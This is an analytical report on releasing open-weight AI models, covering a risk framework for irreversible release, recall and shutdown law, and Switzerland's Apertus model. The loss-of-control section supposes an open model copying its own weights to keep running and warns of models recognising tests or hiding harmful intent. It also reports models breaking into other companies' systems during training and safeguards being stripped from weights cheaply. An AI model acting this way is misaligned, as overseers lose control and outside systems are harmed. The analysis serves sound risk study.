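
Moonshot had its best chance to stop the model between 23 October, when it opened hosted access, and 4 November, when it published the weights. If something alarming had come up in those twelve days, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model completely. Since then, only the companies that host K3.1 Pro can filter requests and close accounts, and only for their own customers. Those controls are still useful, because an attacker who can rent access for $42 a run has little reason to buy a server.

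## Deciding on a release that cannot be undone: the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework and the law

Every developer of an open-weight model has to decide, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whether the model is safe enough to give up control of it for good. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework for making this decision. Concordia AI is a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI is the Chinese company behind the GLM open-weight models. Although developers are free to ignore the framework and Z.AI has an obvious interest in a standard that its own models can meet, the framework is unusually detailed about what to check before release.

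### Six stages

Tse and colleagues started from a general procedure for managing the risks of advanced AI, which Concordia AI had written with Shanghai AI Lab. Many of its steps assume that the developer can limit who uses a model, watch what they do and roll back a bad version. The new framework keeps the same six stages but replaces the steps that stop working once the weights are public:

1. **Risk identification.** The developer lists the ways in which the model could cause harm. These include misuse, such as disinformation with no label to mark it as AI-made, and accidents, such as a flaw that spreads from one base model into many products.
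2. **Risk thresholds.** The developer decides in advance which outcomes are unacceptable ("red lines") and which signs should serve as early warnings ("yellow lines").
3. **Risk analysis.** The developer tests the model against those lines, including versions that testers have modified as an attacker would.
4. **Risk evaluation.** The developer puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines how widely it may release the weights.
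5. **Risk mitigation.** The developer reduces the risk, mostly through measures that take effect before release, and then evaluates the model again.
6. **Risk governance.** The developer, the sites that distribute the model and the companies that host or adapt it each set up their own checks, because the developer's internal rules bind nobody else.

Under the framework, developers should begin the analysis before training by estimating the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. The framework cites evidence that this gap widens as models grow, so the decision to train a larger model already affects risk. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training, the tools a model can use or the form of release. Moonshot's further training of Kimi K3, which more than doubled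 its score at exploit development, would call for new tests.

Outsiders can do some of this work. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek had no veto over the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. The arrangement is reasonable, but the timing is less good. The assessment appeared on 26 November, and the version number suggests that the model dates from August. If the weights were already public when testing finished, the results could inform users and later releases but could not prevent this release.

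### Why open weights face a stricter limit

To set its thresholds, a developer considers four dimensions together.

*Deployment environment* (E) means the setting in which a model runs, including the rules and oversight that apply there. A provider can impose the same conditions on everyone who uses a hosted model, but an open-weight model might run in a regulated hospital or on a hobbyist's computer with no oversight.

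*Threat source* (T) means whoever or whatever could set off the harm, including attackers, careless operators and the model's own faults. The framework distinguishes four levels of user, from ordinary people who rely on published tricks to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Users at one level can help those at another. For example, a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards once and post the result for anyone to download. A safeguard that is hard to remove therefore protects the public only until the first capable group removes it and shares its work.

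*Enabling capability* (C) means the abilities that make a particular harm possible. A developer can assess a hosted model as it will run, with filters and monitoring, but for an open-weight model it has to assess the greatest capability a well-resourced group could get from the weights by fine-tuning them.

*Societal resilience* (R) is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. It is higher when, for example, laboratories check orders for synthetic DNA or companies patch their software quickly. Open models can also increase resilience. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to Z.AI's model after a commercial one refused to help.

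A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The limit on capability has to be stricter for open weights because publishing them removes the developer's protections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer will accept 10 harmful uses a year, and that its filters and account checks stop 90% of attempted harmful uses. It could host a model that would lead to 100 harmful uses a year without those protections, but it could publish the weights only if the model would lead to at most 10.

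Tse and colleagues give no such numbers and ask for a "holistic judgment". Two developers could apply the framework honestly to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and an outsider would struggle to show that either was wrong. The framework also makes the decision depend on a society's resilience, so the same model can be acceptable in a well-defended society and unacceptable in a weaker one, even though people in both can download it. A cautious developer would have to judge by the most vulnerable place the model is likely to reach.

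### Three zones and the release of GLM-5.3

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, if the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions |
| Yellow | Restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or hosting the model while it considers publication |
| Red | Suspends the release until a new evaluation |

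In the yellow zone, the rules for open models differ most from those for hosted models. A provider can release a moderately risky hosted model to everyone and manage the danger with identity checks and monitoring. Those measures stop working once a model's weights are published, so a yellow model should not yet be fully open.

Some of the intermediate options are also less secure than they look. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite Meta's LLaMA 1, a 2023 model meant for approved researchers, as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce. A provider can end a researcher's access to a hosted model, but one approved person with a copy of the weights can share them publicly.

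Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered access through an interface, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The framework presents this as an example of good practice.

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, says that an American developer examined Z.AI's newest open-weight model in September and found that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST called Z.AI's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. According to the committee, someone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

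The committee's chairmen are campaigning against Chinese AI, but the NIST assessment makes their concern hard to dismiss. The early stages may well have given defenders time to fix software, but they did not keep the capability out of public hands. The framework also doesn't say which findings from the partners would have led Z.AI to withhold the weights. A developer should write down those conditions before the first stage begins, when it has less reason to explain away bad results.

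### If the judgement turns out to be wrong

A developer might move a published model into the red zone after discovering a new danger. The framework states that the release "cannot be reversed" and discusses measures that other people can take.

Distribution sites can remove the model or check who downloads it. Hosting companies can monitor their customers and close accounts. Researchers can sometimes identify a renamed derivative by comparing its weights with those of known models or by looking for the developer's watermark. Developers can watch for abuse of similar hosted models and pass on warnings, since that abuse may hint at what people are doing with the open model in private. Banks, hospitals and software companies can strengthen their defences.

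These measures could reduce the harm considerably, especially if most users get the model from a few sites, but each can be circumvented. Further training can erase watermarks, and people who upload derivatives often omit the original's use restrictions. Locks that let a model run only with an authorised key could one day work better, but nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model.

### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

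Kapoor and colleagues measure a release's marginal risk, the danger it adds, against closed models, earlier technology or another relevant baseline. Publishing a model that only repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little danger, even if the facts are alarming.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete.

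They also tried the method on two threats. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable added risk, because users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and run it on an ordinary laptop. For automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged the added risk to be low and knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way.

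Later events have weakened the second finding. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites reports that a hacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. This doesn't discredit the method, because the 2024 analysis stated its assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically, so later analysts know what to recheck.

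The choice of baseline is a more lasting problem. Zhang notes that analysts often struggle to agree on what would have happened without a release. A hosted model is a particularly poor baseline because users can lose access to it. The June 2026 export-control order took Mythos 5 away from its users within hours, and no order could do that to a published copy. An open model therefore adds lasting access even if its abilities match those of a hosted model. The comparison should count only the abilities that would remain if providers withdrew their hosted models.

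The baseline also moves as closed models improve. The framework calls for the most intensive checks when an open model exceeds the best closed ones, and lighter checks when it is well below them. An open model as capable as Mythos Preview would have needed intensive checks in April. Once closed models are far enough ahead, a model with the same abilities could qualify for lighter checks, even though a small hospital with old software might be no better protected than it was in April.

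Many small additions can therefore produce a large total. Suppose that each new open model raises the annual risk of a serious attack by a tenth, and every developer considers that acceptable. After ten releases the risk is

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

times its original level, and after twenty it is 6.7 times. No developer has broken its own rule. The figures are invented, and defences might improve as well. If they cut the risk by a tenth between releases, the two effects almost cancel out, since $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$. Small increases are harmless only if defences keep up, and an assessment of a single model cannot establish that.

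Tse and colleagues recognise that risk can accumulate across releases, and ask developers to review periodically whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold. But no developer controls what its rivals publish, and each can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. A better rule would compare the risk from every release with the risk at a fixed date, as well as with the risk from the latest models. In the example, a total limit of 1.5 times the starting risk would allow four releases and block the fifth. A public body would have to track the total, and developers in several countries would have to respect the limit, which seems unlikely at present.

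### The price of permanence

Kapoor and colleagues warn that their method isn't enough to decide on a release, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. Permanence matters most for these unknown dangers, because a developer that knew about a hazard beforehand could choose not to release the weights.

Let $p$ be the chance that somebody discovers a serious hazard after release. Let $H_o$ be the harm if copies are permanent and $H_h$ the harm if the provider can withdraw the model. Open release is then worthwhile on average only if its benefits exceed those of hosting by at least

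$$p\,(H_o - H_h)$$

For illustration, take a 2% chance of a hazard, a harm of 1,000 units if copies are permanent and 50 if the provider can withdraw the model. The expected harm is 20 units for open release and 1 unit for hosting, so open release needs at least 19 units of extra benefit. All these numbers are made up, and changing one at a time shows which matter most:

| Assumption | Extra benefit needed |
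|---|---|
| Original example | 19 units |
| The chance of a hazard is 0.5% | 4.75 units |
| The chance of a hazard is 5% | 47.5 units |
| The provider fails to withdraw the hosted model one time in five | 15.2 units |
| The developer hosts the model first and finds half of the hazards before publication | 9.5 units |

The answer is proportional to the chance of an undiscovered hazard, which is the hardest number to estimate. The best argument for a staged release is in the last row. A trial period that would reveal half of the hazards halves the expected loss from being unable to undo the release, so it is worthwhile unless the delay loses more than 9.5 units. The trial has this value only if the developer is willing to cancel publication.

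A permanent release also insures users against losing the model. If there is a 10% chance that a hosted model will disappear for good, and its users would lose 100 units, a permanent copy is worth 10 units. The benefits to research, privacy and competition would then have to total only the other 9.

### Leaving out loss of control

The framework leaves out loss-of-control risks, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot readily stop them. Tse and colleagues say they found "no substantial evidence" that open release makes these risks worse than they are for closed models, and promise to add them if that changes.

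There is a fair case for this comparative claim, since the known incidents mostly involve closed models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. Keeping the weights private did not prevent these break-ins. Outsiders can also search an open model for hidden tendencies in ways that a closed model doesn't allow. If developers had to rule out every imaginable disaster, they could never publish anything, and Kapoor and colleagues likewise set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios". Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

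One argument against this is that, by the framework's own account, developers cannot see what happens to a model on private machines, so little evidence would reach them even if the problem were real. There is also reason to expect open and closed models to differ, because nobody can turn off a misbehaving open model for everyone, and an open model that tried to keep running elsewhere could download its own weights, while a closed one would first have to steal them.

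The framework isn't entirely consistent here either. It adopts red lines for loss of control from the earlier procedure and warns that models may recognise tests or hide harmful intentions behind compliant answers. But it leaves loss of control out of its list of risks because of uncertainty, even though it sets stricter limits when the risk of misuse is uncertain.

Excluding loss of control is defensible as a summary of the evidence, but it is a poor rule for an irreversible decision. Waiting for proof does little harm when a provider can withdraw the model later, but an open-weight model that provides the proof will already be public. Developers could instead keep loss of control on the list, mark the estimate as highly uncertain and include it in $p$. That would rarely block a weak model, but it would make release harder to justify for one that can work for days without supervision.

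### Whom a law can order to stop

Zhang observes that British and American government bodies have described restricting the release of frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear mechanism for imposing such a restriction. Existing laws and proposals mostly deal with developers, who have complete control of a model until they publish it and very little afterwards.

The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-weight models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk are not exempt, and their providers must test them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

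These powers could keep a dangerous model off the European market before publication, but they are much weaker afterwards. Under the Act, recalling an AI system means getting it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do any of these to copies held by strangers. The Commission could still fine the developer for breaking the rules or make it take down its own download page.

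The Act can also apply to people who modify a model. Tse and colleagues explain that anyone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Training gpt-oss-120b would cost about $5 million at the rental price assumed earlier, so a third is roughly $1.7 million. That would cover a large company that extends a model, but probably not someone who makes it dangerous by removing its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

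In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. Before training one of the most expensive models, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". An early draft covered all copies and derivative models, and open-source developers objected that they could not turn off other people's machines. The final text covered only training and the copies that the developer controlled. Developers could meet this narrower duty, but it excluded the copies outside their control, which are where the danger of open release begins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The state's later law, SB 53, requires developers to disclose how they manage risks but contains no shutdown duty.

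China's rules could matter more than California's because its leading developers publish many of the strongest open models. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that analysts thought tighter regulation might be imminent. In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. If the final rules keep these terms, Beijing could still intervene before a first publication but would not try to recall technology that is already public. The exemption is sensible because controlling files that anyone can download would mainly burden people who obey the law.

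### Washington's summer debate

The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led American officials to reconsider restrictions on Chinese open models. Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban almost impossible to enforce. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, describes softer options, including limits on government purchases, security warnings and additions to the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist. Z.AI is already on that list, but people can still download its models.

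On 24 July more than two hundred companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter against prohibiting open weights. Anthropic did not sign. The published version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure" and that defenders need capable models of their own. The signatories' support is unsurprising, since many of them build, host or sell hardware for open models, but they also conceded that modified versions of a published model "are difficult to trace or reverse". By September, Mozilla had written that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

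The White House then took the opposite approach to testing. On 4 August it showed AI companies a plan for voluntary government testing of the most capable models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would leave out open models. Xinhua specifies that the exemption is for American open-weight models, which might face testing later if their abilities jump. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the government had still not published the plan and that it remained unclear which models the plan covered.

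This exemption covers the models for which a test before release is most valuable, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. It probably does little harm while American open models trail the best closed ones, but keeping it would be a mistake if they catch up.

### Removing models that companies already use

In November the House chairmen compared Chinese AI models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to set aside $5 billion to remove. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarised their warning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

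There is little evidence that replacing an AI model takes years. The chairmen's foreword uses that figure for the earlier hardware. The House Committee on Homeland Security says replacement "can take months of work" for products built on AI models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, estimated six months for one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. Replacing such models across a whole economy could still take years, because someone must first find them, and companies rename and adapt open models and build them into products without saying where they came from.

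The companies' answers also show why punishing a developer would achieve so little. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. Beijing and Washington therefore have no contract to cancel and no developer-run service to cut off.

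As with gpt-oss-120b, a government that wants to stop such a model has to order the people who run it to shut it down. Airbnb and DoorDash would almost certainly comply, but a criminal with a private server could ignore the order.

For a model released under the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, the four questions have different answers before and after publication:

| | While the developer only hosts the model | After it publishes the weights |
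|---|---|---|
| Which failures does it survive? | Few; the developer's bankruptcy or an order to the developer can end the service | The developer's bankruptcy and any order that binds only the developer; the weights survive, and so does the service wherever others run it |
| Which central point of failure remains? | The developer | The developer's decision to publish, since every copy shares any mistake in it |
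| Who can correct it? | The developer, for every user | Each holder, for their own copies |
| Who can stop it? | The developer, or a government with power over it | Governments can stop hosts and businesses they can identify, but nobody can stop every private copy |

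## A public institution as the maker: Switzerland's Apertus

In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a fully open model. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, whereas OpenAI kept the training data for gpt-oss-120b private. If the Swiss project ended, another group with the money, chips and expertise could rebuild the model.

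### Who built it and what they released

ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023, and researchers from more than ten Swiss institutions take part. The ETH Board, which oversees both universities, gave the initiative 20 million Swiss francs for 2025–2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The universities and outside funders add to this funding. The initiative started with 10 million hours of chip time on Alps, CSCS's supercomputer in Lugano, which was probably worth more than the cash.

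*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it non-English. Training the larger model took several months on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips in the Alps supercomputer.

The team published the final weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with the training code, intermediate checkpoints, evaluation tests and code that recreates the training data. Most of that data comes from existing public collections, such as the web archive FineWeb-2. The team's code selects documents from these collections and removes toxic text, personal information and pages whose owners had opted out of AI training by January 2025. The *Apertus* entry in the OSAI Index, an outside catalogue of open models, also lists the base model's training data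 as released and documented.

Apertus comes close to passing Lin and colleagues' test of full openness, but its tokenizer is harder to trace than its other ingredients. The team adapted it from a model by the French company Mistral, so outsiders can copy it but may not be able to recreate it. This hardly matters for survival, because the tokenizer file will work whether or not Mistral exists. The data is a bigger worry. The team's code is useless without FineWeb-2 and the other collections, so anyone archiving Apertus should store them too.

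### How good it is

The technical report compares the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter model with other open models of the time:

| Test (score in %) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B (fully open) | Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | Qwen2.5 72B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge, many languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
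| Common sense, many languages | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |

Apertus does well across languages but poorly at mathematics and programming. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute part of the gap to reinforcement learning, which most of the other models had received and Apertus had not. Complying with copyright and opt-outs may also have reduced its quality somewhat.

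The makers released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. They trained the larger of the original models on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller on another 4 trillion. The new version can process images and audio, follows instructions better and can reason before it answers. In CSCS (2026), project leader Imanol Schlag says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

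Apertus is not a frontier model. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes an engineer at the Swiss AI company Artificialy who thinks the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Liip, a Zurich software agency, found version 1.5 better but had still not used Apertus in client projects. But the canton of Ticino has adopted it for translating official documents, and by September 2026 the project team knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative versions.

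### What another group could do with it

Suppose the Swiss team dissolved and a hospital consortium wanted to keep Apertus going. The published material would let the consortium do the following:

1. **Audit the data.** It could search the training text for outdated or dangerous medical advice. The makers also included synthetic text for research on memorisation and data poisoning, so researchers can test what the model retained from documents they know it saw.
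2. **Choose a checkpoint.** For most of the run, the team held the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) steady, and reduced it only after 13.5 trillion tokens. A checkpoint from before that point is a good place to resume. The makers used this flexibility themselves when they extended the run from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion.
3. **Change the recipe.** The consortium could remove the bad documents, add newer medical text and correct known mistakes. For example, Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the larger model's learning rate too low.
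4. **Continue the training**, then repeat the later stages that turn a base model into a chatbot.
5. **Test and publish the result**, using the original tests to check that nothing else got worse.

Fine-tuning alone might only hide the bad advice, like the safeguards that *Deep Ignorance* added after training. Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the documents removes the cause, but if the documents were spread through the whole training run, the consortium would have to start from the beginning.

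AI Singapore has already adapted Apertus to Southeast Asian languages for its SEA-LION project. Its representative Leslie Teo told Ibrahim that Apertus was attractive because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data a model was trained on.

Full openness can also lapse when a new version comes out. Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the download page for the smaller model, promised the technical report, training pipelines and intermediate checkpoints "in the coming weeks". It also told users to run the model with the makers' modified software until the standard programs supported it. If the team had dispersed that August, outsiders would have had the new weights but not everything needed to reproduce them. Publishing everything at once would avoid this risk.

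### What a rebuild would cost

Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the main run for the 70-billion-parameter model at around 6 million GPU hours. A GH200 contains a processor of the same generation as the H100, so the rental price assumed earlier, $2.50 per chip per hour, gives

$$6{,}000{,}000 \times \$2.50 = \$15 \text{ million}$$

That leaves out failures, restarts and time spent loading the model. The team estimates that a well-prepared group would realistically need about 90 days on 4,096 chips. This comes to 8.8 million GPU hours, or about $22 million. Starting from a checkpoint is much cheaper:

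| Starting point | Tokens to train on | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning | 15 trillion | $15–22 million |
| Halfway through | 7.5 trillion | $7.5–11 million |
| Just before the final phase | 1.5 trillion | $1.5–2.2 million |

These figures exclude the later chatbot training, experiments, storage and staff. The report lists a core team of 17 people. Assuming each person costs $200,000 a year, a team of that size would add $3.4 million a year.

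A public institution that already owns a suitable supercomputer would spend much less cash. The makers estimate that the chips used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $500,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But other scientists would lose the use of 38% of a machine like Alps for three months. Ibrahim reports that the project's community lead acknowledges a debate in Switzerland about how much public computing power Apertus should get.

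A medium-sized government or a large company could therefore afford to rebuild Apertus, but most of the model's users could not. A rebuilt model would perform only about as well as the original, so few would pay for an exact repeat. The published recipe is more valuable as a starting point for a better model.

### BLOOM after its makers moved on

A public model can be left without a successor when its makers disperse, as happened with the earlier model BLOOM. BigScience, a one-year research project coordinated by Hugging Face, brought together more than a thousand researchers and trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The project released the 176-billion-parameter model in July 2022 and a version that follows instructions later that year, but many participants moved on to other projects.

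BLOOM's weights survived this well. Hugging Face still hosts them, and in 2023 researchers in Finland used another public supercomputer, LUMI, to continue training the model on Finnish text. People outside a project can evidently improve a large public model.

The service and the regular improvements survived less well. No permanent team updates BLOOM, and its use today is probably small and mostly academic, because much smaller models now do better. It was trained on about 366 billion tokens, and Apertus on 41 times as many. Repeating BLOOM's training at the efficiency of the Apertus run would take roughly 340,000 GPU hours and cost less than $1 million. Nobody appears to have done it, and licensing restrictions on parts of the training data would make an exact repeat difficult.

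BLOOM declined more because no one had a continuing duty to maintain it than because files were lost. Apertus is more likely to be maintained, since its makers are permanent institutions and plan to release version 2.0 in 2027. If they stopped, though, it would probably decline in much the same way.

### Sharing the hosting

Public and non-profit groups have begun to run Apertus for people who can't host it themselves. CSCS offers it to Swiss academics. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes Public AI as the model's official international deployer, with a chat website and a service for developers. In the makers' instructions, the larger model runs on four chips. Renting them at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $88,000 a year, which a city or a university could afford, though extra capacity for busy periods would add to the cost.

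Other organisations build products on Apertus or help improve it. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes Alpha Chat, which contributors around the world built in seven weeks. Current AI, the organisation behind it, is trying to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI. Users of Lumo, the AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton, can volunteer feedback, which goes to the Apertus researchers to improve the model, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

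None of these hosts can produce the next version, though. For that, institutions would also have to share the training.

### Sharing the training: Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry in April 2026 so that institutions in different countries could train a model together. In June it announced that BharatGen, an Indian AI company, would lead India's part. The project develops a base model centrally and sends it to partners. Each partner trains it further on its own data and sends back the updated weights, which the project combines into a better base model. Partners keep their data and own any versions they make for their own use.

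AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports the first results, from two trials at sites in India, Australia and the United States:

- Combining the weights half as often, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse.
- The Indian site had more computing power, finished its data first and took in only a couple of updates from the Australian site.
- When one site disconnected, the other carried on with the latest update it had.
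- Further training on culturally specific text changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

The third result is the most encouraging for survival, because the other partners can continue if one loses its funding. The uneven exchange between India and Australia is more troubling, because if a few well-equipped partners do most of the work, the shared model will depend on them even if many countries take part.

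The page also says that no single authority controls the training, yet it describes "centralized technical integration". Whoever runs the core decides which updates to accept. In Kryś and colleagues' terms, this is algorithmic centralisation, and it makes the core a central point of failure. If the AI Alliance dissolved, partners would still have the last base model, but they would have to agree on a new core before they could improve the model together.

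Keeping data at home doesn't guarantee that it stays private either, because weights can memorise text. To try to prevent this, Apertus was trained with a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves about 2% of tokens out of the training target so that the model never learns long passages in full. Tapestry's partners would need similar protections if they train on medical or government records.

Tapestry has not yet produced a model comparable to Apertus. It plans to build a small model by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale one no earlier than the summer of 2027, if it can find enough computing power, data and money. Unlike Tapestry, projects such as Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet, aim to drop central coordination altogether.

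### Where alternatives exist

In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a survey based on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. It concludes that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else. It also argues that these alternatives can be useful without matching the frontier.

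Apertus largely fits this pattern:

| Layer | What Apertus relies on | How easily others could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | With difficulty, since few companies make suitable chips |
| Large-scale training | Alps, one of the ten most powerful supercomputers when Apertus came out | With difficulty, since few public machines are large enough |
| Data | Public web collections | Fairly easily, if somebody keeps copies |
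| Hosting | CSCS, Public AI and private hosts | Easily |
| Applications | Local firms, newsrooms and volunteers | Easily |

The dependence on chips has already caused Switzerland political trouble. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips the country could import, though the Trump administration dropped it that May. Alps would have kept running under the rule, but its replacement might have been smaller.

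The claim that working systems exist is also weaker than it may sound, because a system that works today can still depend on a single grant. The finding that alternatives needn't match frontier models is easier to accept, since a migration office that wants accurate, private translations has little use for a model that can prove theorems.

### Budgets, politics and lost staff

A public university is less likely than a start-up to go bankrupt, and no creditor will force it to auction its models. But a government can cut its budget, new leaders can prefer other research, and skilled staff can leave for better-paid jobs. The ETH Board's funding of 20 million francs lasts only until 2028.

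The three makers also provide less redundancy than three independent institutions would. ETH Zurich operates CSCS, and the ETH Board oversees both universities, so one federal budget decision could affect all three. In the redundancy formula, this is a common cause, $c$.

Money for staff looks scarcer than computing power. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, an earlier call for large research projects, offered up to 1 million francs per project for staff and research costs. In its latest call, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) still offers more than 500,000 GPU hours per project, but it covers these costs only in exceptional cases, up to 200,000 francs. These grants don't fund the Apertus team itself, so they are only weak evidence about its prospects.

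Replacing the staff would be hard. The ETH Board cites estimates that only a few hundred people in the world have the expertise to develop the largest models. While training Apertus, engineers had to diagnose a faulty chip driver, an operating system bug that crashed machines, and slow storage. They documented these problems and their solutions, which will help a successor, but a different supercomputer will have faults that the write-up doesn't cover.

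Adopters may lack the means to take over a model even if its makers leave perfect documentation. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, imagine an organisation that releases a model for a minority dialect with its weights, code and data. Local institutions adapt it successfully at first, but if they lack the resources to maintain it without constant help from the developer, they have gained much less independence than the licence implies. Paris and Rismani conclude that anyone assessing a model's openness should ask whether its intended users can sustain it over time.

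Their example is fictional and can't show how often this happens, but other evidence points the same way. In the developer survey by Mozilla and SlashData, 22% named a lack of specialised support as a challenge with open models, and open models reached production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also warns that limited access to computing power keeps many people from using open models.

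Full openness is still useful, though the objection is strong. Ticino relied on an outside company instead of training its own experts. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* explains that Artificialy fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model for the canton. If Artificialy closed, Ticino could hire another company to continue from the same public base, as long as the canton's contract gives it the fine-tuned weights and the data used to make them.

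Governments could also pay for maintenance directly. Smith and colleagues note that France's 2021 AI strategy included investment in the core developers of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library with more than 3.5 billion downloads. A similar fund for Apertus, financed by several countries, would protect the model better than making more copies of it. Ideally, the fund would start before 2028, while the original team is still there to train its successors.

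### Control of Apertus

Apertus would survive the closure of the Swiss project, the bankruptcy of any company that hosts it and the loss of the Alps supercomputer. The weights would remain available, and hosts could continue the service. Another well-funded group could also carry on the training, which is less feasible with the other models discussed so far.

The central point of failure for Apertus is the Swiss team and its public funding, because nobody else has committed to producing the next version. Apertus also depends on Hugging Face, where most users download it.

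Anyone can correct their own copy, and a group with enough computing power can retrain the model to correct it. Swiss AI handles requests to delete personal data by changing its filters and promising new weights at least twice a year, and it strongly advises users to download the updates every six months. This is a sensible substitute for recall, but users can ignore the advice. The team will also have to release new versions faster to keep its promise, since the first two major versions came out about ten months apart.

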